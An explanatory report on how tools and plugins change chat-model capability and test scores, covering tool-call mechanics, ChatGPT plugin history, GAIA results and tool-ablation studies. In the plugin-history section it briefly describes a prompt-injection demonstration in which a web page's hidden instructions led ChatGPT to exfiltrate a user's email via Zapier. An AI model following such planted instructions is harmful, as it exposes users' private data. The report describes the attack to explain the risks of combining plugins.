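# Plugins and tools in chat models: why tests switch them off and how they change what a model can do

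## What a tool adds to a chat model, and what a test score describes

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, neural networks that take in text and produce more text. On its own, such a model can't access a clock, a web browser or anyone's bank account, so companies connect it to tools. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a search engine or a code interpreter, that runs when the model outputs a request for it. A plugin is a packaged tool that a user or developer adds to a chat product. The first large plugin system was the one OpenAI launched for ChatGPT in March 2023.

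Tools complicate testing because the same model may fail a question without web search and answer it with web search. People who test models often turn tools off. Whether that makes sense depends on what a tool call does and what the tester wants to know.

### How a tool call works

OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), its announcement of the add-ons, that "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text". The text may contain good instructions, but some other process has to carry them out. That process is the harness, the software around a model that gives it the task, runs its tool calls and manages its memory.

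Suppose a user asks what 250 euros are worth in dollars at today's rate, and the harness has one tool, a currency lookup. The steps below follow OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, but the exchange rates are invented.

1. The harness sends the model the question along with a list of the available tools. The entry for the lookup gives its name, a plain-language description of what it does, and the inputs it needs, here two currency codes.
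2. The model writes a structured request instead of an answer. It contains the tool's name and the two inputs, EUR and USD.
3. The harness reads the request and runs the lookup.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation as text: 1.20.
5. The model takes in the question, the tool list, its own request and the result, and continues writing. It answers that 250 euros are worth 300 dollars, or it writes another request and the loop goes round again.

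Without the lookup, the model cannot have the current rate. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of *GPT-6 Astra*, meaning that its training data stop there, so they don't include the rate for a user who asks in December. The model should say so and offer an older rate with a warning. If it presents the older rate as today's, it still multiplies correctly, but the user gets the wrong amount. With an older rate of 1.10, for example, the user reads 275 dollars and is 25 dollars out.

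Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "the model never runs anything on its own", and Google's *Function calling* likewise leaves running the code to the developer's application. The model doesn't receive the tool's code either, only a description beforehand and a result afterwards. If a currency service returns last week's rate by mistake, the model will most likely multiply by that rate. A tool changes the text the model works from and leaves the model itself unchanged. *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026), a research paper on how models learn the behaviour of poorly documented tools, describes this more formally as the model continuing to generate text from an expanded context.

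The tool list is also text that the model reads, so a model with a tool it never calls still gets a different prompt from a model with no tool. OpenAI inserts the tool definitions into the system message, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation, where they take up part of the limited amount of text a model can read at once. Anthropic's interface adds a special system prompt whenever a developer supplies a tool. For Claude Opus 5.5, this prompt is usually 286 tokens (word fragments) long, according to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*. For the sake of accuracy, OpenAI suggests that developers keep the initial list to fewer than 20 functions.

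A model that has a tool may not use it. By default, Claude calls a tool when the request fits the tool's description and the answer is not already in the conversation, and it answers questions about stable knowledge directly. A single sentence in the instructions can change when it calls a tool, and a developer can force a call. A call can also go wrong when the model guesses missing details. Anthropic warns that if a user asks about the weather without naming a place, a model may fill in New York. Similarly, a model might assume "dollars" means American dollars when the user is in Toronto.

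Some tools run on the developer's computers and others on the model company's. Anthropic runs web search and code execution on its own servers, where one request may trigger several searches, up to a cap, before an answer comes back. An evaluator who switches on a company's search tool therefore also uses part of the company's harness.

### Tools that inform, compute and act

The currency question can involve three kinds of tool. One retrieves information, here the exchange rate. Another does computation, and a calculator could multiply the amount by that rate. If the user then says "go ahead and change the money", the harness needs a third kind that acts on the world, here on a bank account.

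*What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024), a survey of research on tools for language models, sorts tools into perception, computation and action. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives examples from tools that developers publish for AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps with some independence. Searching Ticketmaster for tickets is perception, working through a biomedical question is reasoning (the category closest to computation), and sending cryptocurrency through Coinbase is action. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that tools define what an agent can do in the world. Without action tools, a misaligned or mistaken agent can still deceive its user but cannot move the user's money.

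These categories overlap. A search engine is a tool for both computation and perception, as the survey points out, and a command in the database language SQL can calculate a square root, read a record or change one. Code interpreters are especially hard to classify. By the survey's definitions, a program that only calculates is a computation tool. *Lessons Learned from the Consortium*, which the US standards institute NIST produced after a workshop with about 140 experts, puts calculators under reasoning but code interpreters under action. Both choices make sense, because a code interpreter with no network connection is a very flexible calculator, while one with a connection can fetch a web page or send a message. NIST also classifies tools by whether they can only read or can also write, and by whether they work in a trusted environment or an untrusted one such as the open internet. The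 description "with code execution" in a test result is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator also states what the code could reach.

The three kinds of tools help with different failures. Information tools supply facts that are too recent, too private or too obscure for the training data. Computing tools do long calculations in which a single mistake would make the answer wrong. Action tools do what a model can't do by writing text, such as sending an email it has drafted. Many tasks need no tool, and Anthropic lists summarization, translation and general-knowledge questions among them.

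### Model, API and chat app

People use names like "Claude" or "Gemini" for a trained model, the service through which developers access it, and the phone app. The distinction matters here because tools attach to the service and the app.

The model is the trained network. Developers and evaluators use the API to send requests to a model from their own programs. Each request names a model and lists any tools the developer wants. OpenAI's *Web search* explains that a developer enables search by adding it to that list, and the model then may or may not search. The chat app is the website or mobile product where ordinary users talk to a model, and the company has already made many of these choices for them.

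A chat app also involves choices that outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's apps start every conversation with a system prompt and that updates to this prompt do not apply to the API. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version, which covers some chats with web search turned off. It does not publish the versions used when web search is on. An evaluator who calls the same model through the API with search turned on can therefore still be testing something different from what app users have.

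Developers using the API may also be calling a different model from the one ChatGPT subscribers use. OpenAI offers developers a label, "chat-latest", for the latest model available to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users, but in its update of 7 October 2026 it recommended the GPT-6 family for production use of the API instead.

### What a score describes

Anthropic makes the general point about testing in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*: a test of an agent measures the model and the harness working together. It helps to write this down. For a fixed set of tasks and a fixed way of grading them, let the score be

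S(model, tools, harness, budget)

This notation is this report's own shorthand, not a standard one in the field. It is a reminder that a model's percentage score depends on three inputs besides the model, which headlines usually leave out.

The model slot needs more than a brand name. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. The tools slot lists the tools and what each can access. The harness slot covers instructions, result handling and memory management.

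The budget is the tokens, time, money, attempts and reasoning effort that the evaluator allows the model. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before it answers. The number of attempts alone can change a result greatly. If a model solves a task 75% of the time and gets three independent attempts, the chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. An evaluator could report 42%, 75% or 98% for the same model with the same tools, and each figure would be correct for some purpose.

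Call the result with every tool disabled the tool-free score, and the result with a stated set of tools the tool-enabled score. The tool gain is the difference for the same model and tasks:

tool gain = S(model, tools, harness, budget) − S(model, no tools, harness, budget)

The tool gain is a net figure, so it doesn't show how many results the tool changed. In an invented example, a model answers 48 of 100 questions correctly without search. With search enabled, it searches for 40 of the questions, which turns 20 wrong answers into right ones and 6 right answers into wrong ones. The results on the other 60 questions stay the same. The score rises to 62, a tool gain of 14 points, although search changed 26 results. If search had instead corrected 6 answers and spoiled 20, the gain would have been minus 14. A negative gain is quite possible, since a model can call the wrong tool, enter the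 wrong input or copy an error from a web page.

The formula holds the harness and the budget fixed, which is hard in practice. A harness has much less to do when there are no tools to run. Tool results also use tokens, so under an equal token limit the model with tools has fewer left for its own reasoning, and under a looser limit it has a larger budget. One company's score with tools and another laboratory's score without them probably also come from different harnesses and budgets, so the difference between the scores is only a rough guide to the tool gain. The gain also depends as much on the tasks as on the tool. For example, a currency lookup helps a great deal with questions about today's exchange rates but doesn't help with translating a poem.

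Effective capability is what a given user can get done with a model, using the tools and settings available to them, and it is the measure that matters to someone who wants to get work done. Two people using the same model can have very different effective capability if one has search and a code interpreter and the other has neither. A test score estimates effective capability only to the extent that the test's tools, harness and budget resemble the user's.

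### Three questions an evaluator may be asking

No tool setting is correct for every evaluation. According to NAAIMES, an evaluation's purpose shapes every later decision. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which announced draft guidance in January 2026, also puts defining objectives in the first group of practices. For tools, the objectives can be reduced to three questions.

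A researcher comparing two models, or one model with its predecessor, wants to know what each can do unaided. The natural setting is no tools, with the same tasks, grading and budget for each model. With tools on, one model could score higher only because it has a better search engine. Even without tools, the researcher must still choose a prompt and a reasoning effort. On the currency question, this setting shows whether the model admits that it lacks today's rate, and whether it can multiply.

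**What does the product do for its users?** A hospital or school choosing a chat app needs to answer this question. The test should match the conditions of real use as closely as is practical, which NAAIMES calls external validity. It should use the app's own tools and system prompt and the limits of the users' subscription, with nothing added or removed. If the app has search, turning it off would test a different product from the one people use. With search on, a failure on the currency question counts against the product, even if the model failed because it did not call search.

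**What is the most that anyone could get out of the model?** This question usually comes from worry about a capable and determined user, such as someone who wants help with a cyberattack. The evaluator should supply the best relevant tools, a harness that suits the model and a generous budget, and should work on elicitation, which means drawing out the model's best performance. Identical prompts for every model help a comparison but can get in the way here, because a model may do better with a prompt that suits it. Even with good elicitation, a low score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, because someone else may later find a better tool or prompt for the same model.

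## ChatGPT's plugin store and the GAIA benchmark

In 2023, anyone testing ChatGPT with tools had to choose them from a store whose selection kept changing. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4, OpenAI's main model that year, with and without those tools on a benchmark of the same name, a fixed set of questions with known answers. They warned that nobody could exactly reproduce their result for GPT-4 with plugins, and the reasons have a lot to do with how plugins worked.

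### How the first plugins worked

OpenAI announced plugins on 23 March 2023 and gave access from a waitlist, starting with a small number of developers and subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, a paid plan. Twelve companies built the first plugins. Expedia and KAYAK covered travel, Instacart, Klarna and Shopify shopping, OpenTable restaurants, and Wolfram computation. The other five were FiscalNote, Milo, Slack, Speak and Zapier.

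To make a plugin, a developer needed a web service that other programs could call, a specification of the calls, and a short file called a manifest, which held one description for people and another for the model. Users chose which plugins to enable when they started a conversation, and ChatGPT then put the documentation for those plugins into the model's prompt. According to a user guide from MIT Sloan, users could enable at most three plugins per session.

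OpenAI also ran two plugins of its own, a browser and a code interpreter. The browser searched through Bing and read pages as text. It could not submit forms, and it obeyed robots.txt files, which website owners use to tell automated visitors which pages to avoid. The code interpreter ran Python programs in a sealed environment with no internet connection, so in the previous section's terms it was only a computing tool.

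According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), the company began giving all Plus subscribers a test version of browsing and plugins on 12 May 2023, with a Plugin Store where they could install third-party plugins. OpenAI switched browsing off on 3 July because it could give users the full text of a web page if they asked for it, and restored it for Plus subscribers on 27 September. A tester who published a score for "GPT-4 with browsing" in June therefore could not check it in August. Plus subscribers also got the code interpreter in July, which OpenAI had renamed Advanced Data Analysis by the end of August.

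Third-party plugins had a slow start. The software developer Willison (2023) wrote in June that he used browsing and the code interpreter daily but had not found a third-party plugin he kept using. He also relayed a reported remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that plugins had not yet shown product-market fit. A month earlier he had described Johann Rehberger's demonstration of the risk in combining plugins. One plugin fetched a web page containing hostile instructions. ChatGPT followed them, retrieved the user's latest email through the Zapier plugin, and sent its contents to an outside address.

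### From plugins to GPTs, apps and plugins again

OpenAI introduced custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions, reference files and selection of tools, on 6 November 2023 and opened a GPT Store on 10 January 2024. The plugin store closed soon afterwards. According to a notice from Zapier, one of the first partners, users could no longer start conversations with its plugin from 19 March 2024, and existing conversations ended on 9 April. Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* quotes OpenAI's explanation that GPTs had "full feature parity" with plugins. But Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*, recalls that users could combine three plugins in one conversation, whereas each GPT worked separately. Timms co-founded Drag, which has a product in ChatGPT's current directory, so he has an interest in the subject.

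The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI assistants to outside services, so a developer can build one integration that works in both ChatGPT and Claude. Timms dates OpenAI's adoption of MCP to 2025, the same year ChatGPT gained connectors, which link to a user's own accounts, such as Gmail or Google Drive. In December 2025 OpenAI opened a directory of interactive apps that use MCP, according to Alpic, another vendor in this market.

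OpenAI revived the name "plugins" in March 2026, when developers could start distributing approved integrations as plugins, initially only for its coding agent, Codex (OpenAI, *Plugin UI changelog*, 2026). On 9 July 2026, a Plugin Directory replaced the App Directory throughout ChatGPT. OpenAI is also retiring custom GPTs. Its *GPTs in ChatGPT* gives 11 December 2026 as the standard retirement date and directs their creators to plugins.

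As of late 2026, a ChatGPT plugin is a bundle that can include skills (written instructions for a kind of task), connected apps, templates and interactive extensions, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. Some plugins contain only skills, with no outside program. In 2023, users enabled up to three plugins for a conversation. ChatGPT now automatically uses whichever installed plugins are relevant to a request, although what a person can install depends on their plan and region. "ChatGPT with plugins" therefore refers to a very different setup in a 2026 paper than in a 2023 paper.

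### What GAIA asks

Mialon and colleagues, who worked at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT, designed GAIA around questions that are simple but tedious for people and hard for models. Many benchmarks of the time instead tested professional knowledge, where models were already doing well. GAIA has 466 questions, some with a file attached. One comes with a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and asks for the total from food, excluding drinks. A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The system has to identify the smaller figure, find that astronaut's training group, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

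The questions come in three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and no more than about five steps. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and a combination of tools. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps and tools. The researchers based the levels on the steps and tools that human question writers used, and treated the limits as loose.

Every GAIA question has one correct answer, which is a number, a few words or a short list. A program standardizes the formatting of the system's answer and checks whether it matches. It gives no partial credit and doesn't check the working, so an answer the model remembers from its training data counts the same as one it looks up. This marking takes little work and leaves little room for dispute, but a model's score without tools partly measures its memory.

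People scored 92%, but this was also a tool-enabled score, since they had web browsers, spreadsheet programs and whatever else they needed. The score is somewhat inflated because of how the researchers chose the questions it covers. Two new people answered each draft question, and the researchers counted only those where at least one of the two reached the intended answer and any miss by the other was a plain mistake.

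### One question, with and without browsing

A level 1 question asks how many patients the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) website lists as actually enrolled in a January to May 2018 clinical trial of the bacterium *H. pylori* in acne patients. The answer is 90.

The person who wrote the question took eight minutes and eight steps, which is over the rough limit for level 1:

1. Search Google for "nih".
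2. Open the NIH website.
3. Search the site for "h pylori acne".
4. Switch to the results for clinical trials.
5. Open the trial about *H. pylori* and acne.
6. Check that it ran from January to May 2018.
7. Open the table view.
8. Scroll down to "Actual Enrollment" and copy the number.

A model without browsing can't take any of these steps. It would have to remember one cell of one table in a trial registry, which is unlikely. Otherwise, it can guess or say that it doesn't know. A guess scores zero unless it is exactly 90, and GAIA gives no credit for saying "I don't know", even though that is the more honest response.

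A model with browsing can follow much the same steps as the person. It can still fail, for example by opening a different trial of the same bacterium or by copying the planned enrolment instead of the actual one. The website also has to allow automated access. The GAIA team checked this when it built the benchmark, because a browser that obeys robots.txt would fail on a site that blocks it, however good the model was.

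Mialon and colleagues published GPT-4's attempts at a similar question, about the city where Vietnamese specimens from a 2010 paper ended up. Without browsing, GPT-4 said it could not access new information and gave no city. With browsing, it ran one Bing search and found the only fact it needed in the title of a catalogue, which correctly placed the specimens in the Zoological Institute in St Petersburg.

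### The scores from 2023

The figures below are percentages of correct answers. They come from one table in the GAIA paper, which covers all 466 questions.

| System | Level 1 (146 questions) | Level 2 (245) | Level 3 (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine, first page of results | 7.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1 | 2.6 | 0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0 | 5.5 | 0 |
| AutoGPT running GPT-4 | 14.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
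| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3 | 9.7 | 0 |
| People | 93.9 | 91.8 | 87.3 |

These results are too old to judge a current model by, but they show how much GPT-4's score depended on tools even then. The plugins added 21.2 points on level 1, 7.1 on level 2 and nothing on level 3. GPT-4's overall score, weighted by the number of questions at each level, rose from about 4% to about 15%.

For the search engine row, a person typed in each question and checked whether the first page of results contained the answer. It rarely did, so most of the plugin gain must have come from more than a simple lookup. Mialon and colleagues saw GPT-4 with plugins rewrite its search terms and backtrack when a result was not useful. Without plugins, GPT-4 still scored above zero on questions where people had used a browser, mostly because it remembered some of the facts. Plugins helped little with logic puzzles.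 GPT-4 failed one about a dismantled Rubik's cube, even though the question contained all the necessary information.

AutoGPT, a program that let GPT-4 plan its own steps and choose its own tools, scored less than half as well on level 1 as GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins. On level 2 it answered one question in 245 correctly, which was worse than GPT-4 with no tools and therefore a negative tool gain. It also averaged 7.6 minutes per level 1 question, compared with about 40 seconds for GPT-4 with plugins.

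AutoGPT and GPT-4 with human-picked plugins also differed in their tools, prompts and settings, so the 16-point gap between them on level 1 can't be attributed to the human choice alone. The researchers suspected that the way AutoGPT called GPT-4 was partly to blame. To isolate the effect of the human choice, they would have had to give GPT-4 the same plugins in the same app and let it choose among them.

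It is also easy to mix scores from different sources. GPT-4's tool-free score in the paper is an average of three runs, but on Hugging Face's *GAIA Leaderboard* the same team enters only its best run. An early Hugging Face leaderboard, for the 165 questions with public answers, lists GPT-4 alone at 15.1% on level 1, beside the same 30.3% for plugins as in the paper. Subtracting those two figures gives a tool gain of 15 points instead of 21.

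### Why the plugin score was an "oracle" estimate

Mialon and colleagues described the plugin score as an "oracle" estimate, a term for a result obtained with help the system would not normally have. In this case, a person read each question and guessed which tools it needed. ChatGPT allowed either Advanced Data Analysis or up to three third-party plugins, and the researchers chose between these options for each question. When they chose plugins, they often used one that read links, one that browsed the web and one that did calculations.

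In the notation of the previous section, a person filled the tools slot, and its contents changed from question to question. The result estimates how GPT-4 might have performed with a stable set of plugins and a good automatic way of choosing among them, a combination nobody had in 2023.

This oracle score may be below the true ceiling in places, because the researchers made one best guess per question and did not try every combination. ChatGPT's menu also kept them from using Advanced Data Analysis together with third-party plugins, which is a problem for level 2 and level 3 questions that call for several tools at once. So the 0% on level 3 may be partly due to the menu and not only the model.

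GPT-4 with plugins had no API, so the researchers had to type the questions into ChatGPT by hand, whereas they could run the models with an API three times and average the results. The missing API also weakens the comparison between GPT-4 with and without plugins, because the version with plugins ran in the chat app and the version without them ran through the API.

The biggest difficulty was that plugins often changed or disappeared from the store, so the team could not use the same set for the whole study. OpenAI had also removed its browser and brought it back in the meantime. For a question about the colour of an object at the end of the film *Goldfinger*, the earlier browser let GPT-4 refine its search and find the right answer, orange and white. The researchers could not reproduce that run with the new browser, although the question and the model's name were the same.

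### GAIA in 2026

Systems with tools have now caught up with people on GAIA. On the official leaderboard, the entry from CustomGPT.ai Research Lab, dated 3 June 2026, scored 93.36% on the test set, whose answers are private. It scored 97.85% on level 1, 91.82% on level 2 and 87.76% on level 3, each at or above the human score from 2023. The company's post, *CustomGPT.ai Reaches #1 on GAIA with a Provider-Agnostic Agent Harness* (2026), gives the total as 281 of 301 questions but puts level 3 at 89.80%. The two level 3 figures differ by one question, and the total of 281 is consistent with the company's figure.

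The winning entry is a system of several models, listed as GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, a mathematics model from the Qwen family, and a small model called Nemotron-ToolOrchestrator-8B. According to the tracker Steel.dev, the small model sent each task to a suitable tool or larger model in an earlier entry from NVIDIA. In 2023 the researchers did this by hand. Most of the leading systems also combine models, so their scores are a poor guide to what any one model can do.

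The same model can score very differently in different harnesses, though a harness that helps one model can evidently do nothing for another. Researchers at Princeton publish results on the 165 public questions in *GAIA Benchmark*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort scored 64.24% in their general-purpose harness and 35.76% in another. OpenAI's o4-mini, also at high effort, scored about the same in both, at 54.55% and 55.76%.

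Older models' scores have also risen without any retraining. A Hugging Face harness running GPT-4o scored 44.2% on the public questions in June 2024. *From Inertia to Objectivity* (2026) reported 61.82% for GPT-4o in a new harness and 67.88% for GPT-4.1, which scored about 50% in both of Princeton's harnesses. The earlier figures were therefore at least 17 points below what these models could reach, although some of the rise could come from exposure to the answers, which are public. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) found links to pages derived from GAIA in 25 of 803 stored runs of one company's agent.

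A "GAIA score" can also refer to different tests. *Exploring Information Seeking Agent Consolidation* (2026) uses 103 text-only questions, leaving out the images and audio that the benchmark was meant to include. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) uses all 165 public questions with a set of five tools, and has a language model judge whether an answer means the same as the correct one. This is more lenient than the original matching rule, so the same answers may score higher.

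### Which obstacles remain

People mostly no longer need to pick the tools, because models now choose them from a list, both in ChatGPT and through the API. Someone still has to draw up the list, and in ChatGPT, OpenAI influences it by recommending plugins. In August 2026 OpenAI began ranking these recommendations by how long people keep using a plugin after installing it, according to Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). Two testers who accept the recommended plugins a few months apart may end up with different tools.

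The lack of an API is generally no longer a problem, though an API with tools is still not the same as the chat app. Evaluators can now run tests in bulk and keep full records. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Narayanan, 2025) reports 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, with all the logs made public. In 2023, the GAIA team could not get detailed logs of tool calls from OpenAI. Giving every model the same tools can still take some work. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) compared harnesses across five models, but the evaluation software could not yet combine Google's own search tool with the other tools for Gemini, so the study had to patch the software to give all five models equal tools.

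Unstable tools are the obstacle that has changed least. The App Directory lasted about seven months. When OpenAI retires the model behind a custom GPT, it switches the GPT to a similar current model, so even before the December shutdown a tester could return to the same GPT and find a different model in it. Search results and the pages they link to also change from day to day. Mialon and colleagues expected these changes to degrade GAIA over time. They had asked question writers to specify dates and use pages that were likely to last, and suggested replacing broken questions every year.

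GAIA's successor, GAIA2, avoids the live web. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) describes it as 800 public scenarios in simulated apps, where a program checks the agent's actions against a known correct sequence. Simulated apps don't disappear from a store as plugins can, so another team can run the same test next year. But in 2023 Mialon and colleagues had argued against such closed environments, because a test may then measure how well a model has learned a few interfaces. A researcher comparing two models may well accept that risk to get a test that stays the same. A company that wants to know how an assistant handles its customers' real calendars and inboxes has more reason to test on the live versions and record the date.

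## Experiments that compare the same model with and without tools

GPT-4 with plugins earned most of its GAIA score on questions that require looking something up. Researchers also tested its plugins on calculation. Several teams have since run more controlled experiments, keeping the model the same and removing a tool's description, the call or the result. In some of these experiments, tools lower the score even when they work as intended.

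### Science and maths problems in 2023

In *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, Davis and Aaronson (2023) tested GPT-4 on 105 problems they had written. They tested it with Wolfram Alpha, a service that combines mathematical algorithms with databases of scientific facts, and again with OpenAI's Code Interpreter. Davis was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims, while Aaronson was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI. In *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, Aaronson called the project an "adversarial collaboration".

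The problems came in three sets. The "arbitrary numerical" problems are tedious calculations, such as the gravitational force between a gold shell and a copper shell. The "calculation-free" problems need general knowledge and some reasoning. One is whether two people who each live 10 miles from Lake Michigan can live 100 miles apart. They can, but GPT-4 answered no with both plugins. The "motivated numerical" problems are more naturally interesting calculations, often with harder maths.

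A year later, *Testing GPT-4-o1-preview on math and science problems* (Davis, 2024) repeated the test on o1-preview, an OpenAI model that was trained to reason at length before answering and had no plugins.

| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary numerical (32 problems) | 8.25 | 10 | 24 |
| Calculation-free (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 | 48 |
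| Motivated numerical (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 | 18 |

Random guessing would score about 22.6 on the calculation-free set, so GPT-4's results there are weaker than they look. Davis and Aaronson were confident that either plugin made GPT-4 much stronger on such problems, but they ran few tests of GPT-4 alone and said they had no experimental evidence for the claim. The study has no tool-free score, so it can't be used to calculate how much the plugins helped.

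The study is more useful for showing how tools fail. In one question that required no calculation, GPT-4 had to sort eleven items by starting date, including the Precambrian period, the reign of Queen Victoria and the Hundred Years' War. With Wolfram Alpha, it made 40 attempts to get the date of the Hundred Years' War, never phrased the request in a way that produced a useful answer, then stopped and scored zero. GPT-4 can give this date without any plugin. In the Code Interpreter run, it sorted the items without calling the plugin and put 96% of the pairs in the right order.

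Davis and Aaronson call this an interface failure because the model and the tool can each handle their part of the problem, but the model can't phrase a request that gets a useful answer. In another case, Wolfram Alpha returned a correct distance in metres, but GPT-4 failed to convert it into astronomical units despite eight calls, even though the conversion takes one division. GPT-4 made the opposite mistake on a compound interest problem, where it did the year-by-year calculation itself instead of calling Code Interpreter and got the answer wrong.

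With no plugin, o1-preview scored 90 out of 105, while GPT-4 scored about 53 with one plugin and about 58 with the other. On these problems, a better model helped more than either tool. Davis notes that some of the improvement may come from memory, since the problems and answers had been online for a year. Spatial reasoning was still a common source of errors.

### Having a browser and knowing how to use it

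There is a similar gap between having a browsing tool and using it well. In April 2025, Wei, Sun and colleagues at OpenAI published *BrowseComp*, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard to find. A typical question asks for a conference paper whose first author studied at one named university and whose fourth author studied at another. A person could confirm a proposed answer in a few searches, but might have to check thousands of papers to find it.

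GPT-4o scored 0.6% without browsing and 1.9% with it, a gain of 1.3 points, or about 16 more correct answers out of 1,266 questions. OpenAI's o1, which had no browser but reasoned for longer, scored 9.9%. Deep Research, an OpenAI agent trained to search persistently and change its approach when a search fails, scored 51.5%.

GPT-4o's small gain is therefore a poor measure of how useful the web is for these questions. The answers were online and GPT-4o could browse, but it rarely searched well enough to find them. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-4o might have concluded that browsing hardly matters.

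The 50-point difference between GPT-4o with browsing and Deep Research does not isolate the effect of tools, because the two systems differ in reasoning and training as well as search behaviour. OpenAI had also trained Deep Research on data meant to teach this kind of task. Separating these effects would require a score for Deep Research with its browser switched off.

### Splitting a tool's effect into parts

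An ablation is an experiment that removes one part of a system to find out what it contributed. The simplest ablation switches the tool off, but this gives only the net effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Are Tools All We Need?*, split the effect into three parts by testing each model in four conditions:

1. **Reasoning only.** The model works through the problem step by step and has no tool.
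2. **Tool format.** The model gets a prompt in the style used for tool calling, but still has no tool.
3. **Dummy tool.** The model can call a tool, but the tool returns a useless placeholder.
4. **Full tool use.** The tool works.

Writing Acc for accuracy, the three parts are

format effect = Acc(tool format) − Acc(reasoning only)

protocol effect = Acc(dummy tool) − Acc(tool format)

execution gain = Acc(full tool use) − Acc(dummy tool)

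The intermediate terms cancel when the three are added, so

Acc(full tool use) − Acc(reasoning only) = format effect + protocol effect + execution gain

The left-hand side is the tool gain. Zhang and colleagues call the loss from the tool-calling procedure the "tool-use tax". A useful tool can still lower the score if this loss is larger than the execution gain.

The researchers tested two open models from the Qwen family, with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. For questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths word problems, the models had a calculator. For questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, the models also had tools for searching, reading and comparing. The researchers also made versions of each question with distracting sentences. For example, a problem about how many clips Natalia sold might mention that Marcus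 sold clips to other customers.

| Test and model | Reasoning only (%) | Format effect | Protocol effect | Execution gain | Full tool use (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 85.4 | −0.6 | −54.2 | +21.4 | 52.1 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 91.4 | −12.8 | −27.6 | +24.8 | 75.8 |
| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 90.7 | −4.0 | −37.9 | +27.8 | 76.6 |
| HotPotQA, Qwen3-4B | 74.8 | −3.9 | −14.2 | +15.6 | 72.3 |
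| HotPotQA, Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | −0.2 | −1.9 | +1.0 | 83.0 |
| HotPotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 87.1 | −1.4 | −0.8 | +1.6 | 86.4 |

The tool gain is negative in all six rows. The calculator lowered the models' scores on GSM8K by between 14 and 33 points, while the loss on HotPotQA was at most 2.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because one wrong step in a chain of calculations makes the final answer wrong, whereas a model can often answer a factual question from partial evidence.

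The most common failure on GSM8K was stopping too early. The models averaged 1 to 1.5 calculator calls per problem, although many problems need several steps. Asked how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May, a model might calculate 48 ÷ 2 and report 24 instead of 72. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to catch such cases and make the model continue. Combined with a prompt to reflect on the calculation, the classifier recovered about three quarters of the loss for Qwen3-4B, but only 23% for Qwen3-32B and 5% for GPT-4.1-mini.

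The size of the protocol effect should be interpreted with some caution because the prompts differ in more than the presence of a calculator. The reasoning-only prompt calls for step-by-step work before the answer. The tool prompt requires the calculator for all arithmetic, forbids mental calculation, and calls for the final answer before the explanation. With the dummy tool, a model that follows these instructions has no permitted way to do the arithmetic. Much of the 54-point protocol effect for Qwen3-4B may therefore come from forbidding mental arithmetic and then supplying a broken calculator. The execution gain is also inflated because it is measured from the artificially low dummy-tool score.

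The overall loss depends on the prompts but not on this split. It also depends little on the distracting sentences, although the paper presents them as central. On the original GSM8K questions, GPT-4.1-mini scored 93.2% without the calculator and 75.4% with it, a loss of 17.8 points compared with its average of 14.1 across all versions. Both Qwen models also lost more on the original questions than they did on average.

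Better tool output did not always raise a model's score to the level it reached without tools. In one condition, the calculator was set to return the correct final answer whatever the model typed in. GPT-4.1-mini still scored only 82.2% on GSM8K, compared with 90.7% with no tool, because it sometimes received the right answer and reported a different one.

### Problems that only the tool can solve

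Because the tool gain is a net figure, it helps to compare the results question by question. Zhang and colleagues looked at the 780 GSM8K cases that GPT-4.1-mini got right with the working calculator and wrong with the dummy one. The model had also solved 744 of these (95%) by reasoning alone, so the calculator was essential in only 36. On HotPotQA, the model got just 57 cases right with the working tool and wrong with the dummy, but it had failed to solve 25 of these by reasoning alone.

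Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, asked the same question about two agents that work with images, Thyme and DeepEyesV2. Both write short programs to crop or enlarge an image or do a calculation, then continue reasoning from the result. In one example, an agent had to identify the material of a glove in a photograph of street food. It wrote a program that only displayed the original photograph again, and then answered. A model with no tools answered correctly at the first attempt.

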